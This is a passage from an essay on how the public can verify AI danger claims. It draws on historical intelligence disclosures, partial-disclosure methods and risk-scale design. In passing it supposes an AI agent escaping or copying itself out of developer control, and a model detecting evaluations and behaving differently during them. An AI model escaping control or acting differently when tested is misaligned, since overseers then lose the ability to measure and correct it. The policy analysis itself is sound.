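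SB 53 cuts the disclosure lag L in the earlier inequality to 15 days for the state, but the lag can still be a year or more for everyone else. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control in February 2027, just after the first summary. Officials would know by March. Citizens might learn in early 2028 that some company had reported an incident of this kind, which would not be enough to judge whether that company's next model should be shut down. Some secrecy is reasonable because a report might describe an unfixed security flaw, but the exemption continues after the flaw is fixed, when that reason is weaker.

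Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, address who does the checking. According to a 1 July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. The version of SB 813 that the committee examined would create a state commission to set a minimum standard for AI systems and a stricter "advanced" one. Its members would include the attorney general, the head of the state's accountancy board, and representatives of business, workers, civil society and academia. SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 did too.

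The commission would also set procedures for suspending or removing auditors for conflicts of interest or misleading reports. That would partly answer Gyges's objection, since auditors would have something to lose by being too friendly to the companies they audit. But failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable. The commission would have to publish its standards, procedures and criteria, so citizens could look up which tests an auditor should apply, though they might still have to trust the results.

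## What can be shown when the evidence is secret or itself dangerous?

Some evidence that a model is dangerous can't be published safely because it is hazardous information, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. The most convincing proof that a model can help a novice make a pathogen would be working instructions, and for breaking into hospitals it would be the attack itself, which criminals could copy until every hospital had repaired the flaw. Other evidence is commercially valuable, which is one reason for the company redactions and public-records exemptions described earlier. In both cases, the public gets a summary and has to take it on trust.

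Publishing evidence can also destroy its source. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off diplomatic relations. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) recounts that the Soviets then changed their codes, and for two decades Britain could read far fewer of their most sensitive diplomatic messages. AI evaluators risk a similar loss if they publish their test questions, because developers can train the next model on them.

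Governments have disclosed secret intelligence several times to win support for drastic action. Three well-known cases show how much an outsider can learn from a partial disclosure.

### Cuba, 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane took 928 photographs over Cuba in six minutes. Eight days later President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles there and that the US navy would stop further shipments. On 25 October Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed some of the photographs to the Security Council. One series showed a site near San Cristóbal on three dates. In August it was empty countryside. In mid-October it had a few tents and vehicles, and 24 hours later it had seven missile trailers and tents for 400–500 men (Stevenson (1962), in *UN Security Council Address on Soviet Missiles in Cuba*).

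Stevenson invited council members to examine the photographs in a nearby room and challenged the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, to ask Cuba to admit a UN team to the sites. Zorin refused to look at them. According to Time's *United Nations*, Zorin reminded the council that Stevenson had shown it questionable photographs just before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. That was a fair point, although Stevenson had not known at the time that he was repeating a CIA cover story (*Adlai Stevenson*).

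Only trained interpreters could recognise a missile site in the American photographs of Cuba in 1962. Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officers sent to brief allied leaders, describes how the photographs were received in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972). British newspapers were almost universally sceptical on the morning after Kennedy's speech. The American embassy in London released the photographs that evening, without locations, and the journalists seemed convinced. Kent concludes that "never have so many taken so much on the say-so of so few". Newspaper readers had even less to go on, because the printed copies were very poor.

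André Fontaine, a sceptical columnist at *Le Monde*, found another reason to believe the Americans. Fidel Castro had complained in a speech that American aircraft were violating Cuban airspace, so Fontaine accepted that the photographs came from Cuba. The complaint did not prove that the photographs showed missiles, but Castro had no wish to help the American case.

The claim was true. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles, and the United States verified the withdrawal. But Kennedy did not tell the public that, as part of the settlement, he had promised to remove American missiles from Turkey (Holland 2005, *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*).

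### Iraq, 2003

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. He presented satellite photographs, recordings of intercepted phone calls and intelligence reports, and said, "I cannot tell you everything that we know" (Rhem (2003), in *Powell at U.N*).

One of Powell's claims concerned high-strength aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy more than 100,000 of them, and American officials said they were for centrifuges that enrich uranium (Union of Concerned Scientists), while Iraq said they were for conventional rockets. Powell replied that the tubes met a much stricter standard than the United States required for comparable rockets. The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) reports that the State Department's own intelligence staff had objected to the tube claim in a memo two days before he spoke. The public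 saw the memo only later, in an appendix to a Senate report.

Powell also described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Senate committee found that all four of his sources for this claim were bogus, and that an intelligence official who read the speech in advance had raised concerns (The Irish Times' *Cynical attitude in CIA to war details revealed*).

Many governments were unconvinced. On the day of the speech, Cirincione wrote in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat* (2003) that most nations had heard no new evidence of an urgent danger. The United States invaded the following month without France or Canada and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Powell later called the speech a "blot" on his record (HISTORY.com, *Secretary of State Colin Powell speaks at UN*, 2019).

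### Ukraine, 2021–2022

*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes how American officials released intelligence about Ukraine in stages. On 3 December 2021 they gave the *Washington Post* a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs, and predicted a Russian offensive early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. In January they revealed that Russia was building field hospitals and stockpiling blood near the border. On 3 February they said that Russia planned to film a fake atrocity as a pretext for war, and on 11 February they said that an invasion could come "any day now". Britain also said that Moscow wanted to install a friendly government in Ukraine (NBC Bay Area).

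Outsiders could check the troop movements against commercial satellite images and social media videos. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, calls the picture available to the public "exceptionally coherent". But outsiders had no way to check the alleged plots. When a State Department spokesman described the fake video, Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked for the declassified evidence. The spokesman said he had just delivered it, and Lee replied, "No, you made a series of allegations."

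French and German officials saw more than the public did and still doubted Russia would invade. They thought the force was too small to occupy Ukraine. Others at NATO suggested the build-up was an exercise or a bluff. According to Jones, the allies eventually agreed to start planning in case the intelligence was right, even though they still disagreed about it.

Russia invaded on 24 February. The disclosures had helped to unite the allies against Russia but had not deterred it (Riemer 2022, in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*). If they had deterred it, the warning would have looked false, which Dylan and Maguire call the "self-negating prophecy". Regulators could face the same problem with AI. If they block a dangerous model and no attack follows, sceptics can say there was never any danger.

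### Could anyone have told the difference?

The officials' confidence did not distinguish true warnings from false ones. Stevenson called his evidence "clear and incontrovertible", and Powell called his "irrefutable". Someone applying Goldman's track-record test could have doubted both true warnings, because Stevenson had misled the council a year earlier and people in 2022 still remembered Iraq.

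A better guide was whether anyone outside the American government could check the central claim, and what they found. In 1962 Stevenson proposed a visit to the sites, but the Soviet side did not accept. In 2022 private analysts could count tanks themselves. In 2003 the claims were about what some tubes were for and what unnamed informants had seen. UN inspectors in Iraq could investigate the tubes. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

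In February 2003, the public could have known that Powell's main claims were untested and that inspectors already at work could test some of them, even though it had no way to know that his sources were bogus or that his own department had objected. The reasonable conclusion was that he had not proved his case, and he said little in the speech to explain why the inspectors could not have more time.

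The same approach would have had mixed results on Ukraine. A careful reader in early February 2022 would have accepted the claim of a build-up, suspended judgement on the claim about a fake video, and been unsure whether Putin would attack. That reader would have underestimated the danger, but could still have supported preparations, as the doubtful allies did. Checking can therefore show which claims deserve belief, but some claims it does not support will turn out to be true.

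Powell's false alarm may also have made the accurate warnings about Ukraine in 2022 harder to believe. Bayoumi argues in *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren’t believed about Ukraine* that European governments ignored them largely because of Iraq. Iraq is probably part of the explanation, though the French and Germans also had military reasons for doubt.

### Revealing part of the evidence

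AI evaluators have one advantage over spies because they can design a test with disclosure in mind. They can reveal some of the evidence and withhold the rest in at least five ways, but a dishonest party could abuse any of these to overstate or understate the danger.

| Method | What people still have to trust | How to exaggerate danger | How to hide danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the test's design and result, but not its content | That the secret questions are as hard as described | Run several tests and report the most alarming | Make little effort to draw out the model's ability |
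| Test on a harmless stand-in task | That the stand-in is as hard as the real task | Choose an easier one | Leave out the steps where AI helps most |
| Let a cleared panel or legislators review everything | That they are independent and competent, and saw all of it | Show them only the alarming evidence | Appoint friendly members or forbid dissent |
| Seal a document and open it later | That its contents are honest | Seal many predictions and open only those that came true | Never open an embarrassing one |
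| Release the evidence after a fixed delay | That the holder will keep to the date | Impose a measure that ends before anyone can check the reasons | Keep extending the delay |

**Design and result.** Suppose an evaluator asks 60 novices to plan work with a dangerous virus, giving half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. Experts then mark the plans without knowing who wrote them. (This example is invented, as are those below.) The evaluator could publish this design and the number who passed in each group, while keeping the questions and plans secret. Readers could then see that the comparison was fair. Publishing the design before the test would make it harder to drop an inconvenient result afterwards.

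The evaluator could instead use a stand-in for the dangerous task, such as asking novices to grow a harmless virus that requires many of the same laboratory skills. The laboratory trial with 153 participants likewise measured practical work without anyone making a weapon. Since nothing in such a test is hazardous, the evaluator can publish every step and anyone can repeat it. The replica hospital networks in the earlier example are also stand-ins. However, a model may help with a harmless virus and refuse to help with a deadly one, so this kind of test measures the model's ability but provides little evidence about its safeguards.

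Before a regulator blocks a model, a panel of legislators from both parties and a few independent biologists, all with security clearance, could read the full report and say publicly whether the summary is fair. Each member would need the right to publish a dissent, even without giving reasons. In 2003, the public would have learned more about Iraq's aluminum tubes from one sentence of dissent by the State Department's intelligence staff than from another photograph.

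Reviewers also need the underlying evidence. In 2021, the United States withheld much of its raw intelligence from the allies who doubted it. Even the Senate committee that investigated Powell's speech did not see everything. The CIA refused to hand over early versions, and the committee never asked for a document of more than 40 pages that the vice president's office wrote for the speech (Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell’s U.N. Speech on Iraq*).

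*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a division of this kind for AI. Developers would give details of how they train their models to government alone. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers that report their own evidence. The paper notes that the two categories overlap, because a technique for making a model safer may also be commercially valuable. The public would receive neither kind of information, so it would depend on what the experts were free to say.

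**Sealed documents.** An evaluator can prove that a report existed on a certain date without revealing what is in it. The evaluator adds a long random number *r* to the report *m* and puts both through a hash function *H*, a standard calculation that turns any document into a short string of characters:

c = H(r, m)

The evaluator publishes only *c*, the document's fingerprint. Changing a single comma in the report would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the report from its fingerprint or find another report with the same one. The random number stops people from confirming a guess at a short message, such as "the model passed", by computing its fingerprint. When the evaluator later publishes *r* and *m*, anyone can repeat the calculation.

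In the hospital case, the evaluator could publish the report's fingerprint on the day of the test and the report itself once hospitals had repaired the flaw. People would then know that nobody had rewritten the evidence to justify the decision, but not whether the evidence was correct. A fingerprint would not have helped expose Powell's bogus informants, because a false report can be fingerprinted too.

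Sealed predictions are useful for building a track record, but only if someone opens all of them. If an evaluator seals ten unrelated predictions, each with a 20% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

An evaluator who sealed many predictions and opened only one that came true would look very perceptive. An independent body should therefore number the predictions, hold the documents, and open all of them on a date announced in advance.

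**Delay.** Publishing evidence after a fixed delay works well for cyberattacks, because a flaw becomes much less dangerous once people have repaired it. It also works for trade secrets, which lose value as rivals catch up. It does not work for instructions for making a pathogen, which could be as dangerous in ten years as they are now, so the public will have to rely on the other methods for those.

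Whoever holds the evidence will often find a reason to keep it secret longer. After the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Kremlin hid the flight recorder for a decade. A law could set the release date and require a court to approve any extension.

Even a short delay in publishing evidence may last beyond the decision it concerns. If a block on a model lapses after 60 days unless the legislature extends it, and the evidence stays secret for 180 days, legislators will have to vote before the public has seen any of it. They would need to read the full report in confidence before voting, and voters could check their judgement four months later.

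## What makes a public danger scale work?

A risk indicator is a published measure or scale meant to show people how great a danger is and when it changes. It often takes the form of a number, a colour or a word, for people who cannot examine the evidence themselves. Five well-known examples from outside AI differ widely in what they measure and how well they have worked.

| Scale | What it measures | Who sets the level | What follows from it | Record |
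|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torino scale for asteroids, 0–10 | Chance and severity of an impact | Astronomers, from published rules | More observation, and planning at higher levels | Handled a sharp reversal well in 2025 |
| IPC famine classification, 1–5 | Hunger, child malnutrition and deaths | Analysts, then a review committee | Governments and the UN decide | Respected but late, and contested in Gaza |
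| Nuclear event scale (INES), 0–7 | Severity of an event that has already happened | The country where it happened | Nothing | Confusing during the Fukushima accident |
| US terrorism alerts, five colours | Officials' view of the threat | The federal government | Each agency, state and company chose its own response | Abandoned in 2011 |
| Doomsday Clock, minutes to midnight | Experts' overall view of the danger to humanity | The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Nothing | Famous, but impossible to check |

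### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The planetary scientist Richard Binzel developed the Torino scale, which rates the danger of asteroid impacts using published thresholds. An asteroid less than about 100 metres across is at level 0 if its chance of hitting the Earth is below 1 in 1,000, as Binzel explains in Smithsonian magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat*. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. According to the official description of level 3, new observations will most likely return the asteroid to level 0.

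Asteroid 2024 YR4 is about 55 metres wide, big enough to destroy a city. In early 2025 it reached level 3 for a possible impact on 22 December 2032. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025) followed NASA's estimates:

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.2% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
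| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 23 February | 0.005% | 0 |

The peak was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to Live Science's *'That's Zero Folks!'*.

It is normal for the estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse when an asteroid is going to miss. Suppose astronomers start with 100 equally likely orbits, one of which hits the Earth. The chance of impact is 1%. New observations then rule out 68 orbits, all of them misses, which leaves 32 and raises the chance to 3.1%. If the next observation rules out the dangerous orbit, the chance falls to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes the real sequence in the same way. The 3.1% estimate for 2024 YR4 was therefore not a mistake, since it implied about a 97% chance of a miss.

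The International Asteroid Warning Network also formally ended the alarm. In its *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, it told the UN's space office and the group that would plan a deflection mission that there was no significant danger.

Nobody seems to have run a good poll on the reversal, so the public's reaction is hard to judge. The press coverage was relieved and even playful, with nothing like the accusations WHO faced after the 2009 swine flu pandemic. One reason may be that anyone could follow the probability on NASA's website, so the fall did not look like a cover-up. Another may be that nobody had sacrificed anything. If governments had spent billions on a deflection mission in mid-February, people might have been much less forgiving a week later.

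Binzel expects low levels on the scale to become common as astronomers find more asteroids, and considers them "not particularly newsworthy" (*'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025)). His view is sensible, but newspapers will find it hard to ignore an asteroid nicknamed "city-killer", even at a low level.

### The famine finding in Gaza

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) has five phases, and an area in phase 5 is in famine. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) gives three thresholds:

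- At least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day.

In a city of 500,000 people, the last threshold comes to 100 deaths a day.

Analysts cannot classify a famine by themselves. FEWS NET, the American famine early warning network, and other food security organisations wait for a separate Famine Review Committee to examine the evidence (FEWS NET, 2024). The committee was created in 2014, and in August 2025 it consisted mostly of academics, with two IPC officials as co-chairs. It was therefore independent of governments but not entirely of the IPC. Its findings do not trigger any action, but they inform governments and the UN, which can then officially declare a famine (Kekatos, 2025, *Famine determined in parts of Gaza, 500,000 experiencing 'catastrophic' hunger*).

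On 22 August 2025 the committee found famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. This was only the fifth famine classification since 2004 and the first in the Middle East, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza’s Descent into Famine*.

IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) acknowledged that nobody had been able to carry out a representative survey of children's weight and height. The committee relied instead on screenings that measured children's upper arms, for which the famine threshold is 15% malnutrition. Surveys elsewhere in the Middle East had found 1.9 times as much malnutrition by weight and height as by arm measurement, so 15% by arm measurement corresponds to roughly 30% by weight and height. In Gaza Governorate, malnutrition by arm measurement had passed 15% and was doubling about every four weeks.

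The evidence on deaths was weaker. By 15 August the health ministry had attributed 240 deaths in the Gaza Strip to malnutrition, most recently about six a day. The committee thought the ministry was missing most of these deaths, because many people died at home and the health system had collapsed. It inferred that the death rate had passed the threshold, which IPC rules allow when there is clear evidence that two thresholds have been reached and the third probably has been (International IDEA's *Global hunger monitor declares state of famine in Gaza Governorate* (2025)).

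Israel rejected the finding. *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, argues that the correct ratio is 1.3, not 1.9, which would put the threshold for arm measurements at about 23%. By its calculation, malnutrition in the full July data was only 12.2%, and a famine in Gaza City would have killed 100–200 people a day. It also accuses some committee members of political bias, and says the committee admitted on 30 August that the data in its annex were not the data it had used.

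Alex de Waal, a famine expert, told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed and that arm measurements were standard practice when better data were lacking. He said Israel "won't permit humanitarian data collection and then complains about the quality of the ..."

Israel was a party to the war and had an obvious interest in the result, but the published thresholds made a specific argument possible. Anyone can divide 30% by 1.9 or by 1.3 and ask which ratio suits Gaza. If Israel's account of the annex is right, the committee should have published its data from the start. So few deaths were being recorded that the low count is weak evidence against famine, but this also means the committee had to judge whether the third threshold was met. It acknowledged this by labelling its finding famine "with reasonable evidence".

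The committee considered conditions in North Gaza similar or worse, but gave it no famine rating because there was too little evidence. Whoever controls access to an area can therefore keep it off the top of the scale by keeping surveyors out. An AI company could do the same by refusing access to evaluators.

The thresholds also delay recognition of famine. *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine* (Plawiuk, 2026) reproduces an account of a Lancet paper, which argues that the threshold for deaths was designed for rural Africa and that mass starvation elsewhere can therefore go unrecognised for longer. The IPC partly makes up for this with forecasts. In March 2024 it warned that famine in Gaza was "imminent", 17 months before the committee confirmed one. A warning can prevent the predicted famine by bringing in food, though Israel treats the March 2024 warning as a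 false alarm.

Unlike many alarms, the IPC's famine classifications and warnings can be withdrawn. By December 2025, after a ceasefire and better access for aid, no part of Gaza was classified as in famine (United Nations (2025)). In September 2026, the IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) warned of a new risk of famine, and by November the IPC reported that the risk was receding among displaced people around Baidoa.

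### Fukushima, the colour code and the Doomsday Clock

INES, the international scale for nuclear and radiological events, has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below, and governments rate events in their own countries voluntarily (IAEA, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*). After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japanese regulators first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 (Albright and Walrond, *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, 2011). On 18 March they rated three reactors separately at level 5. On 12 April they combined the three ratings into a single level 7, the maximum (IAEA, *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log*, 2011).

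Fukushima's rating rose from level 5 to level 7 because regulators had estimated the total release of radioactive material and stopped rating the reactors separately, not because the accident had become a hundred times worse. They put the release at about 10% of that from Chernobyl, which was also rated level 7. Each level on the scale represents a roughly tenfold increase in severity, so Chernobyl would have been about one level higher if the scale had gone past 7.

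A senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later said that the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) had not played its part as a communication tool (Dalton, 2012, *INES 'Did Not Play Its Part' In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*). The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) explains that ratings are retrospective and should not determine the emergency response. The IAEA now advises governments to announce a minimum rating while the facts are unclear. For example, in the first days at Fukushima, Japan could have announced "at least Level 3", because the true level could have been anything from 3 to 7. The guidance also warns that changing the rating frequently can make people think nobody understands or controls the situation.

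The American terrorism alerts had much deeper faults. Shapiro and Cohen (2007) point out in *Color Bind* that the government never defined "high" or "severe" risk, and that each colour combined the likelihood of an attack with how serious it would be. From 2002 to mid-2007 the level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and rose to orange eight times. None of those alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. In 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current colour, but only 9% had changed their routines because of the alerts.

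Politics further damaged the colour-coded terror alerts. In February 2003 the Bush administration lowered the level to yellow so that it could raise it when the Iraq war began without going to red. By August 2004, 40% of Americans thought politics was at least partly behind the increases. A 2009 task force agreed that the colours needed substantial reform but split evenly over whether to keep them (Security Debrief). In January 2011 the government announced that it would replace them (Thomas and Ryan (2011), in *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April*).

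The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Its experts weigh nuclear weapons, climate change and other dangers together, and decide how close humanity is to midnight. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the experts set it at 85 seconds in January 2026. Taken literally, that puts the world about five times closer to destruction than during the crisis, which no observation could confirm or refute. The clock works well as a metaphor to get people talking, but it would be a poor trigger for a shutdown.

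### Design criteria

The record suggests that a public danger scale should track an observable quantity, with levels fixed in advance and a stated action for each. It also suggests that someone independent should set the current level, and that there should be a procedure for lowering it as well as raising it.

| Scale | Observable quantity | Levels fixed beforehand | Independent setter | Stated action | Way down |
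|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torino | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| IPC | Yes, with access | Mostly | Mostly | No | Yes |
| INES | Yes, after the event | Yes | No | No | By revising a rating |
| US colours | No | No | No | Hardly | Stuck at yellow or above |
| Doomsday Clock | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Five cases are too few to establish which criterion matters most, and the Torino scale had the easiest task, since lobbying can't affect an asteroid and nobody can stop astronomers from observing it. But the failures have identifiable causes. Americans could not tell whether an orange alert was justified because the alert level didn't measure a defined quantity, and they had good reason to suspect that it wasn't justified because nobody independent set the level. The Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level* adds that yellow and orange became so normal that people stopped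 noticing them.

French and British practice supports the criterion that a danger scale should state what action to take. When Shapiro and Cohen wrote, each level of the French system required specific security measures, such as replacing rubbish bins with plastic bags. Britain warned the public only when people could act to protect themselves. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2009), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that an alert is ineffective if it spreads dread without giving people anything to do.

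The north Gaza case suggests a sixth criterion, which is a rule for missing evidence. A scale could have a separate "unable to assess" level with its own consequences, so that nobody gains by keeping inspectors out.

Basing the scale on an observable quantity may be the hardest requirement to meet for AI. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the IAEA's standard vocabulary with letting different organisations interpret a nuclear incident quickly, without arguing about definitions during a crisis. AI incidents fit categories less neatly. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but be unable to improve itself, and people could reasonably disagree about how serious that was.

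### How often is an alarm real?

Even a well-designed scale will produce false alarms, and when a danger is rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose that real danger is present in 1% of weeks. An alarm sounds in 90% of the dangerous weeks and, by mistake, in 5% of the safe ones. (The numbers in this part and the next are invented.)

In 1,000 weeks there are 10 dangerous ones, and the alarm catches 9 of them. It also sounds in about 50 of the 990 safe weeks. Only 9 of the 59 or so alarms are real, which is about 15%. In general, if *b* is the share of periods with real danger, *h* the share of dangers the alarm catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

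P(danger | alarm) = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

A second alarm of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If each alarm sounds in 90% of dangerous weeks and 5% of safe ones, both sound in 81% of dangerous weeks but only 0.25% of safe ones. If 1% of weeks are dangerous, the chance of danger when both sound is about 77%.

| Arrangement | Chance that the danger is real | Dangers missed |
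|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 15% | 10% |
| One alarm that catches every danger | 17% | None |
| One alarm with false alarms in 1% of safe weeks | 48% | 10% |
| Two independent alarms, both sounding | 77% | 19% |
| Two alarms, where half of each one's false alarms also set off the other | 25% | 19% |

Cutting false alarms makes the alarm much more credible, but making it more sensitive hardly helps. However, waiting for two alarms nearly doubles the share of dangers missed.

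The last row matters most in practice, because alarms are rarely independent. NASA's peak estimate for 2024 YR4 was 3.1% and ESA's was 2.8%, but both agencies used largely the same observations, so their agreement confirmed the calculations but not the data. Two AI evaluators who use the same flawed test will make the same mistake. They may also read each other's drafts, or hesitate to raise or dismiss an alarm alone. Two warnings are much stronger evidence when they come from different methods, such as a laboratory test and the records of a company that a model has attacked.

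### When is it worth acting?

A 15% chance of danger may be plenty to act on, or far too little. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of acting needlessly and *L* the loss from failing to act when the danger is real. Acting is wasted with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting is therefore better when pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

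p > C / (C + L)

(If acting costs something even when the danger is real, *L* is the loss after subtracting that cost.)

In the hospital case, suppose that blocking a harmless model would cost $50 million and failing to block a dangerous one would cost $2 billion. The threshold is 50/2,050, or about 2.4%, so a single alarm at 15% would justify a block. Now suppose that a needless halt to all frontier training would cost $100 billion and failing to halt in time would cost $200 billion. The threshold is then one-third, so a single alarm would not justify a halt, but two independent alarms would.

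People can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the measure, because they put different values on its cost, *C*, and the possible loss, *L*. Someone who thinks the possible loss is human extinction will get a probability threshold close to zero, and could use almost any alarm to justify almost any measure. The decision then depends on estimating a very small probability, which nobody can yet do well for AI. The cost of a needless measure could also be very large if it lasted for years.

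The rule is more useful for deciding where to put the levels of a scale. The more a measure costs, the higher its threshold should be. Astronomers pointed a large telescope at the asteroid 2024 YR4 when the chance of impact was 3%, which cost little and soon settled whether it would hit Earth. The colour code, by contrast, attached a high cost to a vague warning. Some estimates put the federal cost of an orange alert at $1 billion a week, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Current Threat Level*.

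### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

The best evidence on the effects of false alarms comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms was associated with 12–29% more deaths.

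Survey results are less consistent. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger et al., 2015) found that both kinds of error made people think warnings were less accurate, which reduced their trust in the National Weather Service. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

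The studies measured different outcomes. Deaths are a more reliable measure than what people say they do in surveys, but places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, such as housing quality. False alarms probably do some harm, but much less than one might expect given that most warnings are false. Sheltering from a tornado takes less than an hour and may save a life, so by the rule above it is worth doing even if the warning is probably wrong.

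Burdensome responses to warnings seem to fade faster. At the first orange terrorism alert, in September 2002, police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on twelve-hour shifts. Shapiro and Cohen report that later alerts did not lead to such unusual measures. Unlike a tornado warning, a successful alarm about terrorism or AI may also leave no visible sign of the danger it averted, and halting AI training is far more disruptive than spending an hour in a cellar. People's tolerance for tornado warnings is therefore a poor guide to how many mistaken AI alarms they would accept.

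The cost of a needless measure, *C*, should include this loss of credibility. Officials can limit the loss by announcing the odds beforehand. If they say that five in six alarms of a certain kind will be false, the first false one will not look like incompetence.

### What happens when people are rewarded for moving the measure

A measure that tracks a danger well may stop doing so once someone has a reason to influence the result. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in monetary policy in 1975.

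Suppose a regulator blocks any model that breaks into at least 10 of 20 replica hospital networks, and a new model breaks into 12. Its developer could make the model worse at hacking, but that would also make it worse at the security work customers pay for. The developer would lose less business by training the model to fail on networks that resemble the replicas. The score might then fall to 8 while the danger to real hospitals stayed the same. If several developers did this, a score of 8 would no longer indicate the same level of danger as when the regulator chose the threshold.

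Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test was running. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. An AI model may also detect a test and behave differently during it, without anyone at the company intending this.

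Pressure can also push a danger rating upwards. President Bush's approval rating rose by about three points on average after increases in the terrorism alert level. This gave officials a motive to raise the level and gave the public a reason to suspect them, but it doesn't prove that they raised it for votes. An AI company could have a similar motive to seek a high danger rating.

Attaching an action to each level therefore makes a scale more useful but also more tempting to manipulate. INES has largely avoided manipulation because its ratings don't trigger any action. A scale that could stop a product worth billions would need stronger protection. The setter could keep some tests secret, replace them regularly, and compare the results with what models do in ordinary use. It could also use several measures that are hard to manipulate all at once. If a model's score on the replica networks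 fell sharply while its other hacking skills kept improving, the regulator would have good reason to suspect the score.

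## Which public indicators of AI danger exist, and how good are they?

No scientific body or government publishes an agreed danger level for AI comparable to the Torino rating that people could follow for asteroid 2024 YR4. In late 2026, the public can look up test scores, company thresholds, incident counts and experts' overall judgements. Each can be judged by whether it rises and falls with the danger, whether outsiders can check it, and whether a change in it prompts any action.

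### Measures of what models can do

METR measures how long a task an AI can finish. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has models attempt the same ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR fitted a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance that a model finishes a task that takes a person time *t* is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

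where *h* is the model's "time horizon" and *k* describes how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. A model succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. In early 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. By late 2026, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Anyone can understand hours of human work, but a time horizon measured in them is easy to misread. For example, a model with a horizon of eight hours and a *k* of 1 (both numbers are invented) would finish eight-hour tasks 50% of the time, two-hour tasks 80% of the time and 25-minute tasks 95% of the time. Describing this same model, one newspaper could report that AI now does a full day's work and another that it can be trusted for less than half an hour. Bengio and colleagues took the cautious approach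 in February 2026, writing that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

A longer time horizon does not always make an agent more dangerous. An agent that can spend a day repairing a shop's website can probably spend a day attacking one, but its time horizon doesn't measure whether it would refuse to do so, or whether it could help someone with laboratory work.

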